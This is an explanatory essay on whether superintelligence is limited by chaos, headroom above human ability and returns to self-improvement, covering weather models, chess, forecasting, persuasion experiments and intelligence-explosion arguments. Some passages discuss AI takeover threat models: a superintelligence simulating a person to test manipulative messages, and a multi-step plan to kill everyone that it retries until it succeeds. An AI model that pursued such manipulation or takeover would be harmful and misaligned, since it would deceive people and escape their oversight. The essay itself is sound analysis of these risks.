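Heninger puts the absolute limit at 12 bounces, because he thinks quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit on precision is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more precise position makes the velocity less certain, but the effect shrinks as the mass increases. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the best compromise between the two leaves an error of about 10^-17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Heat and the roughness of the discs would probably prevent anyone from reaching that precision. Even if someone could reach it, they could predict only ten more bounces, so the mistake barely affects Heninger's argument.

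### Does more knowledge buy more foresight?

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a paper for the FLAIRS-33 conference on AI, Guinn (2020) uses the same logarithm to argue against superintelligence in general. Guinn treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions accordingly. If foresight grows only linearly while knowledge grows exponentially, machines that know vastly more than people might plan only slightly better, or no better at all.

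Guinn's main example is a rule that turns each number into the next by squaring it and subtracting 1.9. Starting from 0.5, it gives −1.65, then about 0.82, and so on without repeating. Guinn treats the numbers as an object's position in metres, second by second. With an initial error of 10^-10 metres, the forecast is wrong by more than half after 49 seconds. Making the error a million times smaller extends this to 74 seconds. Even an initial error of about 10^-35 metres, which Guinn takes to be the smallest measurable distance, makes the forecast horizon only 3.14 times as long. In a simulation of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, the same improvement in precision extends the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

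These figures roughly match the formula's predictions, but they apply only to exact forecasts of chaotic systems, and in some chaotic systems errors grow very slowly. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the planets' positions take millions of years to grow large. If errors grow by 1% per step instead of fivefold, a thousand times more precision extends the forecast by nearly 700 steps. Guinn also acknowledges that some features of a chaotic system are easy to predict. In the squaring example, a rough measurement is enough to establish that the position always stays between −2 and 2.

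Guinn's other evidence comes from chess, where planning is difficult because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. Guinn had the chess program Stockfish play the first 20 moves of 100 games against itself, then choose the next move in each game using larger and larger searches. A move counted as good if it was among the best three that Stockfish found in a four-hour search of about 17 billion positions. The choices improved quickly at first, but a search of about a billion positions was no more likely to find a good move than one of 8 million. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

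This experiment measures how much one program gains from more searching, not how well chess can be played. If Stockfish misjudges a move at every depth, the experiment can't detect the mistake, because Stockfish also sets the standard. Guinn reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. Evidently, better judgement could produce stronger play than Stockfish had at its plateau.

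A small advantage can be enough to beat a rival. Guinn estimates that a player who makes a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. Over 40 moves, such a player has an 87% chance of making at least one better move. A program that can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its competitors can dominate trading. Even if no machine can predict very far ahead, the second-best predictor may still lose most contests.

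### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-known chaotic system that people try to forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the supposed limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. They extrapolated it from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are slightly longer. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that reducing measurement errors to a tenth of their present size would make forecasts outside the tropics useful for about 15 days. In more detailed simulations, errors level off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

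Weather may have a stricter limit than pinball. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz analysed a flow with features of many sizes, in which errors in the smallest features grow fastest and spread to larger ones. Measuring ever smaller features then extends the forecast by less and less. Suppose that measuring features half as large adds five days to a forecast, and each further halving adds half as much as the last. These gains never add up to more than ten days, however precise the measurements become. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, and note that researchers still debate how much it matters in practice.

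AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records, and they now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures with far less computing. They haven't passed the two-week limit in ordinary use. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that their own model and a leading one from Huawei, Pangu-Weather, both made skilful forecasts up to about nine days ahead, where "skilful" means a correlation of at least 0.6 between the forecast and actual departures from normal weather.

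The same models did get past another supposed limit. According to an older estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records, assuming the forecaster looks for a past day that closely resembles today. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather changes, so the estimate was a limit on one method and little evidence of a limit on forecasting from past data in general.

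When researchers make tiny changes to the starting conditions, forecasts from AI weather models drift apart more slowly than those from physics-based models, which diverge quickly, as the butterfly effect predicts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts and found that they also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

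Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the weather. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables at short intervals. But errors grew about eight times more slowly in the first network than in the system it was meant to imitate.

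They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version that advances one day at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time, in which small errors also grew much faster. Some of that loss may come from the number of steps, because a nine-day forecast takes 216 one-hour steps and each can add error. Still, these results suggest that a forecaster can do better by ignoring details it can't track. They also mean that slow error growth in an AI model is poor evidence that the atmosphere is easy to predict.

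This complicates the boldest challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to search for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts in 2020. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days. In a smaller set of 61 starting times, with adjustments over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

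Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also seem to compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. Sensitivity to small changes may also have helped the search for better starting conditions. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a tiny adjustment could in principle grow a billionfold in 30 days, which lets someone who knows the later weather change the forecast a lot.

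Vonich and Hakim point out that the adjustments to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary measurement errors and formed physically sensible patterns. They think small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. If they are right, the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is about twice what meteorologists believed, but a forecaster would still have to find the right starting conditions without knowing the later weather.

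### Can a machine predict a person?

Heninger and Johnson claim that there is also a low limit on how well the human brain can be predicted. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They admit that researchers don't fully know how much chaos in the brain affects what people do.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments and finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies. In one experiment, researchers flashed lights at the retinas of salamanders and humans. Below 9 flashes a second, the nerve cells responded the same way to each flash. Above 9 the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. The same tissue can therefore be predictable or chaotic, depending on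 its input.

Evidence about the whole brain is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal electrical activity show chaos or some kind of noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational study in which two neuroscientists at the Japanese research institute suggest that chaos could help brains calculate probabilities. The study didn't measure whether brains use chaos this way.

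AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes further and claims that, where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching it within a second. Its argument is that errors in chaotic nerve cells typically grow severalfold in less than a second. But how far ahead a forecast can reach also depends on the size of the initial error. At the rate seen in seizures, a forecaster who knew the brain's state to one part in a billion would have 9 to 15 seconds before the forecast failed. In coupled nerve cells from guinea pigs, where errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, the same forecaster would have less than a third of a second. AI Impacts gives no such rate for a healthy human brain as a whole.

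A low ceiling on exact prediction of a brain is therefore plausible, but it would apply to the firing of nerve cells. AI Impacts calls the stronger claim, that people are simply unpredictable, "clearly false". Most people can predict that a colleague will come to work on Monday without knowing anything about her neurons. Even when nobody can predict an individual's choice, the statistics may be stable. If one in a hundred people falls for a fraudulent email, a fraudster who sends 10,000 can expect about 100 victims without knowing who they will be. Heninger and Johnson warn, however, that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

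Chaos does make one kind of manipulation less likely. A superintelligence might try to simulate a particular person, test thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that works. If the simulation diverges from the person within seconds, this method is much less useful, and the superintelligence has to rely on general knowledge of people, as human manipulators do. AI Impacts suggested measuring how well such manipulation can work by studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved, but had not done so.

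### Predicting and controlling

Professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that earns points and sends it back to the flippers. They score mostly from the predictable parts of the table and try to keep the ball out of the chaotic ones, so they need to predict only one short, reliable shot at a time. Heninger describes this style of play himself, but it contradicts his claim that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The limit of 12 bounces applies to the ball's path among the discs, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the highest possible score.

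Frequent corrections can work even when the motion is chaotic. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and return it to within a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the machine would reduce it to 1 millimetre again. It could do this for a million bounces, because it would never have to predict more than one bounce ahead. Heninger's rules don't allow such nudges. Under them, a player with millimetre precision loses track of the ball after two bounces, and a player with atomic precision after 12.

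According to AI Impacts, whoever controls a chaotic system must be able to influence whatever the chaos amplifies, and must act before errors have grown too large. People can influence the weather slightly by seeding clouds, but steering it would require new adjustments every day. Complete control of a brain could require precise microscopic inputs more than once a second. But a persuader doesn't need that much control, and can often watch how someone reacts to one conversation before planning the next.

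An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on what it can't predict. A farmer who doesn't know whether the summer will be wet or dry can plant a crop that tolerates both, or buy insurance. Such plans usually mean giving something up, and there may be no plan that works in every future. But the farmer only has to know how each plan would turn out in the main cases, which is much easier than forecasting each day's weather in July.

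Chaos rules out some feats that people attribute to superintelligence. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that leaves the AI's machines able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance if its links depend on chaotic events. If a plan has ten links and each has an even chance of working, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. But an agent that can see the result of each link and retry each failed link needs only about 20 tries on average to complete all ten. Retrying takes time and access, and gives people more chances to notice a takeover attempt.

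The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use a related argument to suggest that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They claim that extra intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

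AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in chaotic conditions but doubts the rest of the argument. Good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find and use, and the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect but is unlikely to be close to zero, because humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

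## How much room is there above human ability?

Headroom is small when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, as with predicting fair coin tosses or a pinball's path after a few dozen bounces. A superintelligence would do no better than a child at noughts and crosses or at predicting coin tosses. Headroom is large only where much better performance is possible and people have not reached it, so researchers have to estimate it task by task.

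In slides published by the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists several limits on human ability and concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess". He puts chess under limits of computation, writing under intrinsic limits, and medical research under limits of knowledge. More computing power helps a lot at chess. It helps less at writing if good writers are already close to the best that readers can appreciate, and a brilliant doctor still can't know whether a new drug works until somebody tests it.

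### Board games

Chess players' strength is measurable because the Elo rating system turns a gap between two ratings into an expected result. If the gap is D points, the weaker player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of the available points, with a draw worth half a point. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any human has reached. The best chess engines have ratings of about 3,650 on the main computer lists. Taken at face value, the gap of 768 points means that Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 84 games. The comparison is rough, because the computer lists rate engines by their games against each other and not against people.

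The distance from the engines to perfect play is much harder to estimate. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan once extrapolated from the errors in human games that a flawless player would be rated around 3,600. Engines are now rated higher than that and are still improving, so either the estimate was too low or the two rating scales don't match. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of these positions the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, which is more than any human could plan.

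Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, an engine that almost never loses from the normal starting position already gets nearly the best possible result against a perfect opponent. Top correspondence players, who are allowed to consult engines, draw nearly all their games. Engines could still get better at setting problems for weaker opponents, so today's engines may have more room to improve against people than against a perfect player.

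Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat that version 100–0. Go players measure large differences in skill by the number of handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, and still won. Professionals, who had never seen a perfect player, used to guess that they would need three or four stones against one.

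A Go program can be far better than humans and still have serious weaknesses that a perfect player would not have. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, without a computer's help during play. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to attack KataGo. He slowly surrounded a group of stones, and KataGo failed to respond to the danger.

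### Research mathematics

Many mathematical problems have a best possible answer, although mathematics as a whole has no top score. One example is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the maximum is 12. In 11 dimensions the best arrangement people had found contained 592 spheres, and mathematicians had proved that no arrangement could contain more than 868, so the human record could be beaten by at most 276. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

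The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT and proofs of the 1979 conjecture about algebraic formulas would be better evidence of a lot of room above human ability, if they are correct. Specialists had worked on the 3-SAT question for 27 years and the conjecture for 47. But when journalists reported the results, no full review by human mathematicians was on record. Anthropic's proof of the conjecture had passed a machine check, which confirms that each step follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture.

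If the results hold, people were below the ceiling on those problems, but nobody can tell by how much. A human might have found the same proof a year later. Companies also choose which successes to publish, and outsiders don't know how many other problems their systems failed to solve. Competitions are even less informative about how much room there is above human ability. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, five students got full marks, so a superintelligence could at best have tied with them.

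### The argument from human expertise

Chess and mathematics have exact rules and clear feedback. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala makes the case that there is a lot of room above human ability in messier tasks too. He accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that people are not necessarily close to them. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best achieve a goal, and asks what makes some people better at this than others.

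According to the research he reviews, experts recognise patterns and use them to simulate what will happen next. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter and quieter than it should have been, and the lieutenant ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement. The lieutenant hadn't known the house had a basement, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. He had noticed that the fire did not match the pattern of an ordinary kitchen fire.

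People can simulate only a little at a time in their heads. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is small. Computer models can track thousands of variables, and an AI could pursue many lines of inquiry in parallel and combine what it learned. Even a few more variables may help. One expert Klein studied used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast Poland's move to a market economy fairly accurately, while less skilled experts considered only the first two and didn't attempt a simulation.

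Machines can also find patterns that people miss. Sotala reports that software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. He adds that whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed theories about what to look for. Some subjects that seem random to us may therefore be predictable to a system that can detect more of their structure.

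Biology gives another reason to doubt that humans are at the ceiling. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, brains use a lot of energy, and nerve signals are slow. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly where the constraints stopped human brains from improving. Sotala concedes that sharply diminishing returns probably begin somewhere and that nobody knows whether this point is near the human level.

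Several of his predictions concern learning in fields with good feedback, where AI has since done well. In 2017 he suggested that superhuman mathematics might come from combining theorem provers, which can check whether a step is valid, with a learned intuition for which steps are worth taking. His argument is weaker for fields such as long-range politics, where feedback arrives late or never and machines may have as little to learn from as people do.

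### Forecasting

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor disagree with Sotala about forecasting. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that the best humans are already close to the lowest error any forecaster could achieve.

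The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what is at stake. On the version Sotala uses, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. Suppose that events of some type happen with frequency q and a forecaster always gives them probability p. The expected score is

2 × q × (1 − q) + 2 × (p − q)^2

If the true probability of an event, q, is 80%, even the ideal forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.32. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.34, so better forecasting could lower it by only 0.02. Nearly all of the error is due to chance.

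But q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a better forecaster can sort these events into four-fifths that are 95% likely and one-fifth that are 20% likely. The average is still 80%, but the best expected score falls from 0.32 to 0.14, because some of the apparent chance was due to missing knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on machines having few such distinctions left to find, while Sotala's argument depends on there being many.

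Sotala's main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose best participants became known as superforecasters. At the end of the first year their average score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others (lower is better). They forecast more accurately 300 days ahead than the others did 100 days ahead, although they had no special expertise in most of the subjects. Ordinary forecasters therefore had plenty of room to improve. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, so a machine could have improved on it by at most 0.07 on the same questions. The questions changed during the project, so some of the improvement may have come from easier ones. For political events three to five years away, accuracy falls towards chance, and nobody knows how much of that comes from ignorance.

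In mid-2025 the best general-purpose AI models were still worse than the top forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, but possibly as good as its average user, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025). Given the same news articles, the models were less accurate when asked for the forecast as part of a story. A specialised AI system did better that summer, finishing among the top ten in Metaculus's Summer Cup, according to *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a Guild of Scientific Troubadours blog post relaying an article in *Time*.

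A later blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argues that AI now beats the best human forecasters. Its evidence is mostly trading profits that people reported to the author, including one person who claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. The author concedes that this could be luck but notes that the same trader reported similar gains on two prediction markets. Such reports overstate the typical result if successful traders are more likely than unsuccessful ones to talk about how they did.

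An earlier claim of superhuman forecasting is a reason for caution. The developers had tested their system on past events from after its training cutoff. In the discussion under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a critic offered to bet that the system would do worse on events that had not yet happened, and another reader asked how the developers had prevented contamination. A search for old news can easily return an article that was edited after the event and reveals the answer.

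The contest result and the trading stories make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look less likely to be right than it did in 2025, but they don't refute it. To refute it, an AI would have to repeatedly beat teams of trained forecasters on questions fixed in advance. Even then, its advantage might be small on questions the best people already answer well.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something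 non-political.

The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
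|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points in their experiment and the coached debaters by 4.1 in theirs, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance. No individual debater, tournament winner or online worker had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

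The AI won largely by writing more. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

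This suggests that much of the room above human ability in text persuasion comes from typing speed and instant recall, and that it may run out fairly soon. Tripling the number of claims gained the AI about four points. If the pattern held, another four points would take about 110 claims, or replies of nearly 900 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need 22 minutes to read six such replies, while the typical conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes. A more capable system could still choose better claims, but reading speed would limit how many it could use.

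The advantage also faded over time. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers by text. Experienced politicians, salespeople, or people who already know the listener might do better.

The fourth experiment came closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because it asked people to give up money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But giving a few pence to a respected charity hardly goes against a person's interests the way handing over a password or their life savings would.

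A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that evidence has already falsified their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The experiments are strong evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than trained people, at least in text, but the narrower prediction about self-interest remains mostly untested. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and a debater allowed to send the AI's replies would presumably have matched it.

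### Does more intelligence get more done?

An AI that beats people at a task may not achieve much greater results in the world. Intelligence has diminishing returns when each extra unit achieves less than the one before, usually because something else has become scarce. Economists see the same pattern when a farmer hires more and more workers for one field. Whether AI self-improvement speeds up or fades similarly depends on the returns to further AI research.

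Within the human range, greater ability seems to keep leading to greater achievement. Sotala cites a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people. About 1% of the general population holds a patent. In the study, 3.8% of people in the bottom quarter of the most able 1% held one, compared with 7.5% in the top quarter and 19% in a group selected at one in 10,000. Participants in the top quarter were also about seven times as likely as those in the bottom quarter to get tenure at a leading American university. These are correlations, and the most able participants may also have had better schooling or stronger interests. Getting a patent or a university post also depends more directly on thinking than success in most activities does.

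Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a data centre running millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and asks what would hold it back. He names five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and machines take time to react, and some experiments must follow one after another.
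- Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, can't settle some questions without new results from accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints through laws, through habits, and by refusing to take part.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Amodei still expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold acceleration. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in high estimates, but his figure can be set against simple arithmetic. If a share s of a project's time consists of waiting that intelligence cannot shorten, and AI does everything else k times faster, then the whole project becomes

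1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. Even instant thinking would save only four years, which makes the work 1.7 times faster. A tenfold acceleration is impossible unless the fixed share is below 10%.

Amodei's estimate therefore requires AI to reduce the waiting time, and he argues that over time it could, by designing better experiments and inventing faster laboratory methods. AI could also reduce the number of failed trials by picking better drug candidates. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if every trial took as long as before.

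Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the human constraints. In a follow-up to their essay, they argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. Narayanan's slides give the example of radiologists, who still have work although nobody seems to have identified an ability at which they outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. How far the argument applies depends on who controls the constraint. A hospital can refuse to let an AI read scans without a doctor, but no regulator has to approve a mathematical proof or a fraudulent email.

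The boldest forecasts assume that a shortage of skilled labour is the main limit on technological progress. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably, within a year or two, develop spacecraft approaching the speed of light or machines that build things molecule by molecule. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts. But it doubts that anyone has shown such systems would then develop these technologies so quickly, because researchers have studied how capable AI might become much more than how hard particular technologies are to build.

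Epoch AI proposes to study one technology at a time. A researcher would define it precisely, state how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimate how long they would take. People have worked out what is feasible before anyone could build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI knows of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

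Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples of such forecasting, and that failures may be much more common. It also recognises that nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, and suggests studying a billion AIs at the level of top human experts instead. If these AIs could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Failure by the expert-level AIs would not rule the technology out, because a smarter system might find a design they had missed. The estimate would still identify the obstacle, and some obstacles, such as six years of trials, are easier to imagine designing around than others, such as the speed of light.

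## Why would self-improvement lead to a sudden leap?

If AI can overtake people at chess and mathematics, it may also overtake them at AI research. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, because a machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better designer.

His argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but it doesn't establish how much better the machine would be or how soon it would arrive. The gains could shrink with each generation, or each generation could take 20 years. Later authors tried to estimate the size of the gains and the time between them.

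### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

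- Equivalence: there will be AI.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each of his premises assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, gets in the way. To support equivalence, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. To support extension, he argues that people can usually improve a program or a learning method once it works. An exact simulation of a human brain would be an exception, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

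The argument for amplification uses Good's reasoning. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine then builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This works only if a more intelligent designer can always make a proportionately more intelligent product. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than humans, even though the first gain is the same.

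Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It could also apply to a narrower ability than general intelligence. A series of systems could improve at programming in the same way, but the result would matter much less if they didn't also improve at science or persuasion.

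The argument so far doesn't show that the rise would be sudden. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean "within decades", and to justify a faster pace he also assumes that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect the process to take most of a century. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines, will choose not to build the next generation.

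### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky went further and argued that the gains could be large and the generations short. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment, in which an AI uses its thinking to get better at thinking. The size of the explosion depends on the return, meaning how much the AI improves for a given amount of thinking.

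He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. If k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

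The speed of a chain reaction thus depends on the delay between rounds as well as on the return. For AI, the delay might be hours if a system can improve its own code, months if it has to train a successor, and years if it needs new chip factories. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI must behave like uranium. He uses the reactor to introduce three possible outcomes:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1, because each equal gain in performance takes many times more computing than the last. Suppose the gain is the natural logarithm of the effort. Then 1,000 units of effort yield a gain of 6.9, and adding those 6.9 units to the effort raises the gain by only 0.007.
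- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up everywhere.
- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, so one system can improve enormously before it needs new factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion is human evolution. A human brain is a little over three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall structure, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits this comparison is greatly oversimplified. If it is roughly right, improving brain design did not become dramatically harder on the way to the human level, and the practical benefits were huge.

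He also argues that reinvestment can do more than it has in human history. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could run on more or faster processors and rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. Bostrom adds that a digital mind is easy to copy and edit, and that its memory is easy to expand.

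Yudkowsky argues separately that even steady progress could look like a leap. He thinks the least intelligent person and Einstein are very close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might then pass through it in months. Chess is evidence against this, because machines took 30 years to cross the human range. A program first played in human tournaments in 1967, at the level of a modest amateur, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997.

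### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom summed up the problem in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first, people supply almost all the effort. As the AI becomes more capable, it supplies more, until its own work becomes the main source of further improvement. Bostrom calls this point the crossover.

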